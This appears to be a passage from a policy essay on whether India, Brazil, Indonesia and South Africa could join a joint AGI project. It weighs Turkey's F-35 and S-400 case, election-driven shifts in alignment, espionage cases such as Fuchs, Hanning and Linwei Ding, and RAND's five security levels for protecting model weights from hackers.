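Turkey joined the US-led F-35 stealth fighter programme in 1999 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian long-range air defence system, for an estimated $2.5 billion, according to *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to*, an article by the Turkish news site bianet. Washington offered American Patriot missiles instead and told Turkey it could not have both the S-400 and the F-35. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019. Five days later the US announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme.

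The technical reason was that an S-400 radar stationed near F-35s for years could help Russia learn to recognise the faint reflections that remain after a stealth aircraft's shape and coating have reduced its radar signal. The radar could observe the same aircraft repeatedly, at distances and angles its crew already knew. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) called the system a "Russian intelligence collection platform". Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, objected to having it close to places where the programme repaired and housed the F-35s, according to the US Department of Defense's *U.S. Begins Process of ‘Unwinding’ Turkey From F-35 Program* (2019). These officials didn't say how the recordings would reach Russia, but visiting technicians and software maintenance are the obvious routes.

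In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs called this claim baseless and complained that Washington had ignored a proposal for a working group with NATO. Turkey had a point, because Russia had stationed S-400s in Syria in 2015 and Israel was flying F-35s in the region by 2018. But Russia would learn less from an Israeli aircraft briefly detected at long range than from years of readings beside a Turkish base, where the crews would know exactly which aircraft was overhead.

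After Turkey bought Russia's S-400 air defence system, its companies lost more than $9 billion of expected work on over 900 F-35 parts. Six F-35s that Turkey had already bought stayed in storage in the US, along with the $1.4 billion it had paid for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026). The US also imposed sanctions under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that requires them against anyone who makes a "significant" deal with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors (Boehning, Carey et al., *United States Imposes Sanctions on Turkey under CAATSA Section 231*). In December 2020 it banned export licences for Turkey's arms procurement agency and froze the assets of the agency's head, as Pompeo, then secretary of state, announced in *The United States Sanctions Turkey* (2020). Turkey's foreign minister reportedly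 said in 2025 that the sanctions had held up about $20 billion of spare parts for its F-16 fighters.

India signed a contract for five S-400 systems, worth $5.43 billion, in October 2018, when CAATSA was already in force. Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, warned India in March 2021 that the purchase could trigger sanctions. The first system arrived that December, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia to deliver remaining two S-400 regiments to India in 2026*. By September 2025 the US still hadn't invoked the law, because the deal "has not been formally completed", according to NDTV's *Russia Will Complete Deliveries Of S-400 Missile Systems To India In 2026* (2025). This explanation is weak, because the law applies to significant transactions, and the US sanctioned China's arms procurement agency in 2018 soon after China received its first S-400 equipment.

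In 2018 Congress widened the president's power to waive the sanctions, with India, Indonesia and Vietnam in mind (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). The president would have to certify that a waiver served US security, that the country was reducing its dependence on Russian arms and that it was cooperating with the US on important interests. The fall in Russia's share of India's arms imports fits the second condition quite well. Successive presidents neither published a waiver for India nor imposed the sanctions on it. In the week the US punished Turkey in 2020, ThePrint summed up the American message in a headline as "India safe".

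The Indian and Turkish cases are still developing in late 2026. India has four S-400 systems in service and expects the fifth in January or February 2027, according to Gupta's *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026). Its defence ministry approved five more in March 2026 but hasn't signed a contract. On 1 December Trump said that Turkey would get its F-35s after it agreed to give up ownership of its S-400s, according to bianet. But a 2019 American law forbids the transfer until the US government certifies that Turkey no longer has the system or any associated equipment or personnel, and that it won't acquire the system again. Turkey is still looking for a country to take the S-400s and, according to UNN's *Turkey is ready to get rid of Russian S-400s* (2026), wants to settle the matter before a Democratic-controlled Congress sits in January 2027. *Still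 a Flight Risk* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group JINSA, argues that giving up the system should only be the start of a longer test.

The Russian foreign minister says Turkey needs Russia's approval to transfer its S-400s to a third country, so Russia can still obstruct Turkey's return to the American F-35 programme seven years after the first S-400 delivery. One report in July named the UAE as a possible buyer. The UAE receives American AI chips under separate security conditions, and if it took the S-400s, the US would have moved the problem from an ally to a candidate for the joint project.

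### What decided the outcome

The sanctions make the cleaner comparison, because India and Turkey bought the same Russian missile system, the same US law applied to both, and only Turkey was sanctioned. Strategy best explains the difference. Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China, and the Congressional Research Service's *India-Russia Relations and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2022) noted that American strategy in the region treated India as crucial. Washington also held Turkey to a stricter standard as a NATO member, since the White House said the allies had promised each other to move away from Russian systems.

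Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme is a less useful test, because India was never in the programme. Washington might have expelled India too if it had been a member. In February 2025, however, Trump offered to work towards selling F-35s to India without publicly demanding that it first give up its S-400s. India hasn't taken up the offer, so nobody knows whether the Pentagon would have insisted on that condition, as it did with Turkey.

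Ties to the SCO had very little to do with either outcome. Turkey became an SCO dialogue partner in 2013, and Washington kept it in the F-35 programme for another six years. India became a full member in 2017, and Congress widened the sanctions waiver to benefit India the following year. Washington removed Turkey from the programme because the S-400 air-defence system it bought from Russia could have collected data on the F-35's stealth.

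The United States responded with a mix of technical rules and political discretion, and for a joint AGI project the technical rule is the part worth copying. Under such a rule, a member's laboratory could have Chinese servers or project research, but not both, and this would apply to Germany as well as Brazil. Discretion is harder to defend. If the US excused India because it was useful against China but punished a less useful member for the same equipment, the project's secrets would be no safer in India, and other members would learn that they could bargain over the rules. Turkey's case suggests that a condition written into law holds up better. In July 2026 Trump said he was open to selling Turkey the aircraft, but later that month his State Department told Congress that Turkey hadn't met the terms.

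### When governments change

The S-400 dispute developed over years, which gave Washington time to keep the F-35 out of Turkey, but an election can change a country's direction much faster. BRICS invited Argentina to join from January 2024. Javier Milei won the presidency in November 2023 after campaigning against close ties with China, and he declined the invitation in December. Argentina has since ordered combat aircraft from Denmark, a NATO member, although its previous government had also considered a Chinese-Pakistani model.

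Indonesia moved in the opposite direction. President Joko Widodo held back from joining BRICS in 2023, but his successor, Prabowo Subianto, took office in October 2024 and brought the country into the group within three months. A project that had assessed Indonesia's alignment in mid-2024 would have had to revise its judgment by January 2025.

Brazil would probably have moved towards Washington if fewer than 2% of voters had switched in its 2026 presidential election. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won a fourth term on 25 October with 51.79% of the vote against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, according to The Indian Express' *Brazil election* (2026). Bolsonaro, who had led in the first round, refused to accept the result and said he would try to have it annulled. He had campaigned on closer ties with Trump, while Lula has used BRICS to increase the influence of poorer countries, according to KJZZ's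 *Brazil's left-wing President Lula elected for fourth term* (2026).

The result makes Brazil's position in BRICS fairly predictable until Lula's term ends in January 2031. Brazil's participation in WAICO is less certain, because its Congress has to approve treaties and the new one is conservative. For the project, the narrow margin matters more than who won. If the project lasts a decade or two, Brazil will hold several presidential elections in that time, and any of them could reverse its alignment. It therefore makes little sense to admit or reject Brazil because of who governs it this year.

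Dependence on China has changed much less than what leaders say about it. Milei had called China's leaders communists he wouldn't deal with, but he kept the currency credit line that Argentina's central bank has with China's, and a Chinese-run space tracking station in Patagonia stayed open. Jair Bolsonaro, Flávio's father, often attacked China as president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022. In those years, trade with China grew by about half, Brazil stayed in BRICS, and the country held a 5G auction that admitted Huawei. A new government may therefore change a country's willingness to help China or Russia sooner than it changes their ability to pressure that country.

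### Why a secret can't be recalled

When the US removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, it could keep the aircraft because they had never left American soil. It stopped training Turkish personnel and found other companies to make the parts, but it could not take back what Turkish manufacturers had learned from making more than 900 of those parts. Similarly, if a member of a joint AGI project changed sides, the project could suspend the member's vote, stop selling it chips and close its accounts. But the member's officials and engineers would still know the research they had read and worked on, and a new government could order them to hand it over.

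So the project has to consider every government likely to hold office in a member state while the project's secrets are still valuable, not only the one in power at admission. That period may be short for some research secrets, since training methods age quickly and a rival may discover them independently. A government that came to power five years after its engineers left the project might find little worth passing on. The loss could be much greater if the government changed while the member was still receiving new material. The danger therefore comes mostly from recent disclosures, and the project could reduce it by showing members new material later, at least when they don't need it to vote.

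Relations between established allies also change. In 1984 New Zealand, a Five Eyes member, elected a government that later refused visits by nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US responded by sharing less intelligence and suspending its defence commitment, though the partnership survived. Turkey had been in NATO for 67 years when the US removed it from the F-35 programme. George and colleagues attribute part of the recent surge in European arms imports to doubts about whether the US would still defend its allies. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including the UK, Germany and the Netherlands, with tariffs over Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. The US would hold 52% of the votes in MacAskill's design and half the computing, so a change in its alignment could damage the project more than any change among the candidates.

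New Zealand's quarrel with the US didn't push it towards Moscow, and nothing suggests that a German or Japanese government would hand AI research to China after an election. A political shift is probably more likely to lead to disclosure in a country with weaker habits of cooperation with the US. But those habits take decades to build, and a country outside the project has less chance to form them.

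### American pressure and the case for hedging

The US also tried to make alignment with BRICS expensive. In July 2025, while BRICS leaders were meeting in Rio de Janeiro, Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on any country that sided with what he called the group's anti-American policies. He had earlier threatened 100% tariffs if the group tried to replace the dollar. The US is not known to have imposed a general BRICS tariff. Nine days after the July threat, Trump announced a trade deal with Indonesia, the newest member, that cut its planned tariff from 32% to 19%.

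Individual members fared worse for other reasons. In August 2025 the US raised tariffs on many Brazilian goods to 50%, citing the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro. It also raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. In February 2026 the US agreed to cut India's rate to 18% after Trump said Modi had promised to stop buying the oil. Later that month the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs didn't authorise them. This weakened the tariff threat but didn't end it, because the US can still use other trade laws.

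This pressure may have backfired in India. Within days of the 50% tariff, Modi attended an SCO summit in Tianjin, on his first visit to China in seven years. The trip was being prepared before the tariff took effect, and it doesn't show that India would share secrets with Beijing. But if the project punished a member to make it cut foreign ties, the member would have more reason to keep other suppliers and partners in reserve.

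Defenders of the candidates say that India, Brazil and Indonesia are hedging, spreading their purchases and memberships because they don't trust either side to look after them. The Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2025) grouped India with Turkey and Saudi Arabia as "global swing states" looking for advantages from competition between the great powers. Such a state has good reason to refuse a Chinese demand for project secrets, because if it gave in, it would lose its standing with the US and become more dependent on China, which it has been trying to avoid. India's arms purchases fit this account, since it has bought less from Russia and more from France, Israel and the US while keeping Russia as a supplier.

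The argument is good as far as a government's intentions go, and it makes the blackmail in the missile example less likely to succeed. It is much weaker on equipment. Turkey was also hedging when it dropped a planned purchase of Chinese air defences in 2015, said that Western suppliers had offered poor terms, and bought from Russia while staying in NATO. An S-400 radar beside an F-35 would have recorded the same reflections whatever Turkey's reasons for buying it. Hedging also gives a member a reason to build its own AI in case the project fails or expels it, and its engineers could most easily start from what they had learned in the project. They might then work on the national programme in laboratories with Chinese servers or partners, which the project's rules would not cover.

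## Spies and insiders in candidate states and established allies

A government that wants to keep the project's research secret may still lose it if one of its engineers takes money from a foreign intelligence service. Counterintelligence is the work of finding and stopping such people and the foreign officers who recruit them. Sceptics about India, Brazil and Indonesia tend to assume that these countries are worse at this than the project's likely founders. No known published study tests that assumption for a joint AGI project, so the comparison has to start from known spy cases, which are a poor sample.

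### Why members depend on each other's vetting

Counterintelligence has four main parts: vetting, monitoring, investigation and prosecution. Before a person gets access, officials confirm their identity, read police and credit records, and ask about debts, foreign relatives and past employers. They repeat the check every few years, because someone with a clean record at 25 may have a gambling habit at 40. Once people have access, they report foreign travel and suspicious approaches, and computers log who copied what. When something looks wrong, investigators follow it up, usually in secret and often with help from other countries. Prosecution removes the spy and may deter others, but a trial can force a government to reveal how it caught the person, so governments sometimes choose not to prosecute.

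A joint project could monitor its own sites, but it would have to rely on member states for much of its vetting. An American official who wanted to know whether an engineer from Pune had unpaid debts would need India's help. In NATO, each member state vets its own citizens and the other members accept the result. If a joint AGI project did the same, someone cleared by Brazil could see the same files as someone cleared by Britain.

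The Manhattan Project accepted Britain's assurance that the scientists it sent were reliable. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British subject and who arrived in the US in late 1943. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had a report from the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist, but it cleared him, and one of its officers advised against mentioning his politics to the Americans. Fuchs went on to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium design. American codebreakers found traces of him in Soviet messages in 1949, and he confessed the following January. Talks on renewing nuclear cooperation between Britain and the US then collapsed.

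American vetting also failed at Los Alamos, where three Americans, the physicist Theodore Hall and the army technicians David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer, spied for the Soviet Union. But the British mission had only about two dozen scientists, against thousands of American staff, so even with one spy, Klaus Fuchs, it had far more spies per head. One case can't establish a rate, but it illustrates how a partner usually sends a few people, most of them senior enough to learn a lot.

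A more recent case is Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer with access to a shared intelligence network. In 2007 he walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to spy. He sold material for more than four years, much of it from Canada's American, British and Australian partners in the Five Eyes, until the FBI warned Canada about him. He had received a top-secret clearance despite going bankrupt in 1998, a standard warning sign.

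### Brazil's identity papers

Russian intelligence used Brazil to give its officers new identities. A New York Times investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, found that the goal was "not to spy on Brazil, but to become Brazilian". The officers obtained genuine Brazilian documents in false names, started businesses and relationships, and after some years moved to the US, Europe or the Middle East. They exploited a patchy civil registry and widespread corruption, according to Polskie Radio's *Russian ‘spy factory’ uncovered in Brazil* (2025).

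Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian with Brazilian papers, lived as Victor Muller Ferreira. His papers listed an invented father and, as his mother, a woman who had never had children, according to *NYT*, the Ukrainian World Congress's summary of the investigation. He earned a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in Washington and then tried to join the International Criminal Court in The Hague as an intern, but the Dutch authorities turned him back in 2022. Mikhail Mikushin, another Russian with Brazilian papers, studied in Canada and became a guest researcher at a Norwegian university. Police arrested him there in October 2022.

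Brazil's federal police ran a three-year investigation called Operation East after a foreign tip. They searched identity records for people with a valid birth certificate but no trace of a childhood. They unmasked at least nine Russian intelligence officers, including a couple living in Portugal, according to bne IntelliNews' *Brazil dismantles Russian 'spy factory' in major counterintelligence operation, NYT reports* (2025). Services from the US, Israel, the Netherlands and Uruguay supplied intelligence. Police arrested two of the officers, and the others went back to Russia.

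The weak registry matters to a joint project because vetting starts with identity. A vetting officer would have found Cherkasov's documents in order, but would probably have caught him by looking for a former teacher or neighbour. Part of this risk exists whether or not Brazil joins, since Johns Hopkins and the Canadian and Norwegian universities accepted Brazilian identity documents without any joint project. Established allies have the same weakness to some degree. Two of the Russian officers the FBI arrested in 2010 had been living under the names of Canadians who died as infants. Brazil's membership would bring more Brazilian applicants and give their documents more weight, but Brazilian police now have more practice than anyone else at spotting false Brazilians.

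### Indonesia's disputed breach

In April 2021 Insikt Group, the research arm of the American security company Recorded Future, saw computers inside Indonesian government networks communicating with malware control servers that it attributed to Mustang Panda, a Chinese hacking group. The intrusion reached at least ten ministries and agencies, including the State Intelligence Agency (BIN), according to *Indonesian intelligence agency compromised in suspected Chinese hack* in The Record, which Recorded Future owned at the time. The researchers traced the malware back to at least March but couldn't determine how it got in, according to The Jakarta Post's *10 state bodies allegedly hacked in latest Indonesian cyber breach* (2021).

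Indonesia denied the breach. On 14 September, a BIN spokesman said the agency's server was secure but that it was still looking into the report (Tempo, *State Intelligence Denies Hackers Compromised Its Internal Networks*, 2021). SecurityWeek reported that an official said the authorities had found no evidence of a compromise at the intelligence service. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless lists the case in its tracker of state-sponsored hacking, saying the hackers had access to intelligence servers for at least five months (*Targeting of Indonesian intelligence agencies*, 2021).

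Outsiders can't tell whether the breach happened. Recorded Future saw only the network traffic, and it sells threat reports, so it gains from a striking one. The Indonesian statements covered only the intelligence service, not the ministries, and an agency with poor logs could miss a breach and deny it in good faith. The timing is more troubling, because Recorded Future notified Indonesia in June and July, according to South China Morning Post's *Indonesia denies report of Chinese hacking group breaching intelligence agency servers*, and The Record's article says that the authorities hadn't replied to the company.

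A successful intrusion alone doesn't distinguish Indonesia from the established allies. In 2015 the US admitted that hackers, whom its officials linked to China, had taken the vetting records of about 21.5 million people. Those files describe the debts, relatives and past troubles of people with clearances, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. The American response differed in that the government told the victims and the head of the agency that lost the files resigned.

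### India's missile engineer and South Africa's commodore

In October 2018 Indian police arrested Nishant Agarwal, an engineer at BrahMos Aerospace, which makes cruise missiles. Investigators said that Pakistani intelligence had approached him through fake online profiles, and they found malicious software on his laptop, according to Outlook India's *Bombay HC Quashes Life Sentence Of Ex-BrahMos Engineer*. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in June 2024. In December 2025 the Bombay High Court overturned that sentence because prosecutors hadn't proved that any missile data reached Pakistan. It set aside the espionage and cyber-terrorism convictions and upheld only a three-year term, according to the legal publisher SCC Online's report on the court's order. Agarwal had already served more than six years. The ruling may not be final, because the police appealed and India's Supreme Court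 listed the appeal for 31 August 2026, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Supreme Court to Revisit BrahMos Espionage Case Acquittal*.

The case gives mixed evidence about Indian counterintelligence. The police noticed the approach, but a trial court imposed a life sentence that the evidence didn't support. India had made a much worse mistake in 1994, when police arrested the rocket engineer Nambi Narayanan on false spying charges. The Supreme Court awarded him compensation in 2018. The US has made similar errors. In January 2022 its Justice Department dropped charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor it had accused of hiding ties to China.

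Agarwal's alleged recruiters were Pakistani, as were those of Pradeep Kurulkar, a director at India's defence research organisation. Police arrested Kurulkar in 2023 after the organisation reported him. India's agencies have good reason to look hardest for Pakistani recruiters, but it is less clear how well they would spot Chinese or Russian ones. A Russian intelligence officer might find recruiting easier, because BrahMos is a joint venture with a Russian company and Russian and Indian missile engineers meet as part of their work.

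The best-documented South African case is that of Dieter Gerhardt, a naval officer trained in Britain who offered his services to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and spied for it for about twenty years. He rose to commodore and commanded the Simon's Town dockyard, and he passed on British as well as South African military secrets. The FBI arrested him in New York in January 1983, reportedly after a Soviet officer working for French intelligence identified him. Gerhardt served the apartheid state, so his case is weak evidence about South Africa's present services.

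In 2015 Al Jazeera published hundreds of secret documents from the files of South Africa's State Security Agency, including letters from foreign partners. One concerned a British attempt to recruit a North Korean. The government promised an investigation, but no prosecution is known to have followed. In 2018 a review panel appointed by President Cyril Ramaphosa found that politicians and factions had taken control of much of the agency. That finding is probably a greater concern than any single spy for a project that relied on the agency's clearances.

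### Austria and Germany

Austria is an EU member outside BRICS and the SCO, though not one of MacAskill's founders, so its case helps test whether membership in those groups identifies the risky countries. On 20 May 2026 a Vienna jury convicted Egisto Ott, a former officer of Austria's domestic intelligence service, of spying for Russia. He had passed on data from three phones belonging to senior interior ministry officials and sold a laptop from another EU country to Russia's security service for €20,000, according to Vindobona's *Vienna Espionage Thriller*. The court sentenced him to four years and one month, and his lawyer announced an appeal.

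Austria was slow to act on warnings about Ott. Foreign services, probably including the CIA and MI6, raised concerns in 2017 because he was forwarding data from his official email to a private account, according to The Insider's *Jury finds former Austrian intelligence officer Egisto Ott guilty of espionage*. Austria suspended him but did not arrest him until March 2024. His superior, Martin Weiss, was also an associate of Jan Marsalek, the fugitive businessman who directed Ott's work. Vetting can do little when a suspect's supervisor belongs to the same network. In July 2026 prosecutors charged both Ott and Weiss with a further breach of secrecy, according to News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026).

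The German case is more serious for the project, because Germany is a proposed founder. On 6 October 2026 police arrested August Hanning, president of the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND, until 2005, and Manfred D., who had run his office there. Prosecutors say the two agreed in 2010 that D. would sell BND documents for use in Hanning's private consulting work, according to Outlook India's *Germany’s Ex-Spymaster Arrested*. They also say Hanning used some of the material to write an analysis for a foreign intelligence officer, though they haven't established whether the officer received it.

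Hanning obtained about 2,000 documents between 2010 and 2022, reportedly including some from foreign partner agencies, according to The Insider's *Former German intelligence head arrested on suspicion of espionage* (2026). Berliner Morgenpost's *Informationen als Ware* reports that his lawyer admits he held confidential papers but denies that he passed on anything that harmed Germany or took money for it. No court has ruled on the charges. Even on the defence's account, classified papers left the BND and nobody there seems to have noticed.

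D. worked for four BND presidents in turn and could print secret papers for their briefing folders. He reportedly rode home in official cars that guards hardly checked, and sometimes gave a bag of documents to a president's unsuspecting bodyguards, who carried it out for him, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BND-Spionageaffäre* (2026). Der Spiegel reports that the BND had approved his second job with Hanning. The parliamentary committee that oversees the services had warned in May 2023 about consulting work by former senior officials, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kontrollgremium des Bundestags fordert Konsequenzen aus dem Fall Hanning* (2026). The government can't say how often former officials report such jobs or how often it forbids them, according to ntv's *Fall Hanning offenbart "erschreckende Sicherheitslücke"* (2026).

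The damage spread to Germany's partners. American services are reportedly reviewing their cooperation with the BND, though they would still pass on urgent warnings of terrorist attacks, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Medien* (2026). The members of a joint AGI project would find it harder to scale back cooperation selectively, because they would share laboratories and staff as well as reports.

German prosecutors also accused Carsten L., a serving BND officer, of passing secrets to Russia through an acquaintance, and the FBI helped the investigation (Los Angeles Times, *Germany arrests a second suspect in Russian espionage case*, 2023). In May 2026 police in Munich arrested a married couple on suspicion of working for Chinese intelligence. Prosecutors say the couple cultivated many scientists at German universities and research institutes to learn about technology with military uses (Times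 of Oman, *German authorities arrest 2 on espionage allegations*, 2026). If the allegations are true, a joint AGI project would be an obvious next target for the same approach.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

The California case of Linwei Ding involved the material closest to what the project would have to guard. Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files on its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors told the jury about more than 500 files. During this time a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. While he was in China promoting it, an intern used his badge to make it seem that he was at his desk, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and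 a China startup*.

Google's monitoring missed a year of Ding's uploads. According to the 2024 indictment, the company caught a later upload in December 2023 but accepted his written assurance that he had deleted the files. It searched its records and found the earlier copying only after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. By then, Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

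In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to hand the secrets to it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less one day for the thefts, exceeding the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge considered too low. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network of five Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

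Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, sold defence information to a Chinese officer for $12,000 and was sentenced to 200 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*. Much of the gap between his sentence and Ding's comes from the law. Google's files were trade secrets, and to convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, which is hard to do. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that in July 2026 the department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. A government project could classify its research, which would bring stricter vetting and heavier penalties. A member state whose laws treated the project's methods as ordinary business information would offer weaker protection,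 even if its counterintelligence was good.

Ding's case also shows that foreign insiders can gain access without a treaty admitting their country. He was a US permanent resident, and a private company had hired him and given him access. Other proposed founders lose technology in the same way. South Korean police counted 27 cases of technology leaking abroad in 2024, about three-quarters of them to China.

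### What a list of cases can't measure

A country with few known spy cases may have few spies, poor investigators or a government that rarely discloses the cases it finds. Suppose country A has 20 foreign agents in sensitive jobs and catches half of them, while country B has 40 and catches one in ten. If both countries disclose every case, A will look worse, with ten known cases to B's four, although A has ten agents still at work and B has 36. These figures are invented, but any comparison of real countries by known cases has the same flaw.

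Estonia has 1.3 million people and has convicted around twenty of them of spying for Russia since 2008, more than many much larger countries. This is partly because Russia spies harder on its neighbors and partly because Estonia looks hard for spies and publishes what it finds. Brazil and Indonesia have hardly any well-known prosecutions of insiders who spied for China. Given how much business China does in both countries, this is weak evidence that such spies are rare.

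Delays in exposing spies also distort the count. The public learned only in 2007, when Russia honoured George Koval after his death, that he had spied on the Manhattan Project from Oak Ridge and Dayton, and it learned about Seborer in 2019. A comparison of AI spies made in 2026 will miss any who are exposed decades later.

The way a case came to light is more informative than the number of cases. The table covers eight of them.

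| Case | What first exposed it | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs (Britain) | American codebreakers | About 8 years |
| Gerhardt (South Africa) | Reportedly a Soviet officer working for France | About 20 years |
| Delisle (Canada) | FBI warning | More than 4 years |
| Cherkasov (Brazilian papers) | Foreign intelligence services | About 10 years |
| Indonesian ministries | American security company | At least a month |
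| Ott (Austria) | Foreign services' warnings | About 2 years, then 7 more to his arrest |
| Ding (US) | Google, partly through his public pitch to investors | About 19 months |
| Hanning (Germany, alleged) | Search in an unrelated child abduction case | About 15 years |

Foreigners exposed six of the eight cases, three in candidate states and three in Britain, Canada and Austria. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, so the proportion means little. But foreign tips clearly matter, and a country gets more of them if it has close partners who trust it. Some of the difference between Canada and Indonesia may therefore come from how often the United States warns each of them. Joining the project could help a candidate detect spies, since the other members would have a direct interest in warning it.

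Governments' responses to warnings are easier to compare, because they depend less on luck. Canada arrested Delisle within weeks of the FBI's warning. Brazil followed up a tip about one man with a search that found at least nine spies. Austria left Ott at large for seven years, and Indonesia publicly denied the problem. The candidates did not respond consistently worse than the allies. But this comparison rests on one case per country, and a different Brazilian police chief might have dropped the case.

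### Rankings and their limits

No public index compares how well countries catch spies. National cyber rankings concern defence against remote hacking and are little help in judging the risk from recruited insiders. The United States has good data, including a 2017 study for the Defense Department by Katherine Herbig of 209 Americans involved in espionage since 1947, but no comparable public study exists for India, Brazil or Indonesia.

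Corruption scores are the nearest substitute. An official who takes bribes for a building permit might also take one for a birth certificate or a clearance. In Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index for 2024, where 100 is the cleanest score, Brazil received 34, Indonesia 37, India 38 and South Africa 41. MacAskill's nine founders ranged from 64 (South Korea) to 83 (New Zealand). This large gap is probably the best statistical support for the claim that candidates would vet people worse. But the index records the opinions of experts and business people about the public sector as a whole, and a well-paid laboratory with its own security staff may be very different. The index also gave the UAE 68 and Austria 67, both above the US at 65, though few American officials would conclude that their secrets are safer in either country.

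The US government makes better comparisons in private, when its officials assess whether a country can protect classified military information before sharing it. The US signed general agreements on protecting such information with India in 2002 and Brazil in 2010. It had diplomatic reasons to sign, and the agreements don't oblige it to share anything in particular. Still, they suggest that American officials, who had seen evidence that isn't public, thought both countries could protect some secrets.

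An opponent of admission can fairly cite Brazil's registry, Indonesia's response in 2021 and the state of South Africa's intelligence agency, and a vetting officer could check something specific in each case. India is harder to judge. Its agencies are experienced and do catch insiders, but almost all the public cases involve Pakistan, so they show little about how the agencies would perform against other countries' spies. The cases give no good reason to think that a cleared Indian engineer is more likely to sell secrets than a cleared German one. There is some reason to think that Indian or Brazilian officials would know less than German officials about the engineers they clear, mainly because of corruption and poor records, but the size of that difference is unknown.

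Today, an American AI company checks the Indian engineers it hires, and the American government vets those who do classified work. If India joined and the project accepted its clearances, India would vet some of the people who now go through the American system, as well as officials in Delhi who would otherwise never see the research. Joint rules could narrow the difference between Indian and American vetting, but they couldn't supply records that a member state doesn't keep. If the project started with thirty Indian researchers, it could send its own staff to interview their teachers and former colleagues, but it would struggle to do this for three thousand.

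## Protecting model weights and research from hackers

Hackers can steal from a member state even if all its officials are loyal, so the project's security would also depend on how well each member defends its computers. AI companies and researchers usually rate such defences on a five-level scale. No AI laboratory, in the United States or elsewhere, is known to have reached the top level, which is meant to resist the best state hackers.

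### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) describes the protection a system needs against one class.

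| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storage on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage behind software that makes copying hard |
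| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, and supervised access for everyone |

By RAND's definition, leading state hackers can mount more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-priority operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's researchers wrote that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, but only that someone could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5, the top level, stops most of its attackers.

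Weights are worth this trouble because a model is expensive to train but cheap to run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen model of that generation for less than half a cent per 750 words.

Weights are also easier to defend than most secrets. The owner gathers the copies onto a few servers and encrypts them. Staff use the model through a narrow program that returns answers but not the file. If the owner also limits outgoing data, a thief who gets past the program needs either a lot of time or a way to remove the limit. For example, if the weights filled two terabytes and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them out would take 23 days of continuous traffic. At SL4 the limit is in the hardware, so an intruder who controls the software can't lift it.

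In 2024 RAND's researchers judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and an AI company can't match a government's knowledge of unpublished attack methods or its powers to vet staff. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a report on a possible US government project, interprets RAND's finding as a sign that the security of very powerful AI may be beyond the private sector. This is one of the better arguments for a public project, with or without India.

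RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The requirements for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses that nobody can publicly test against a real top-priority operation.

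### Where the laboratories stand

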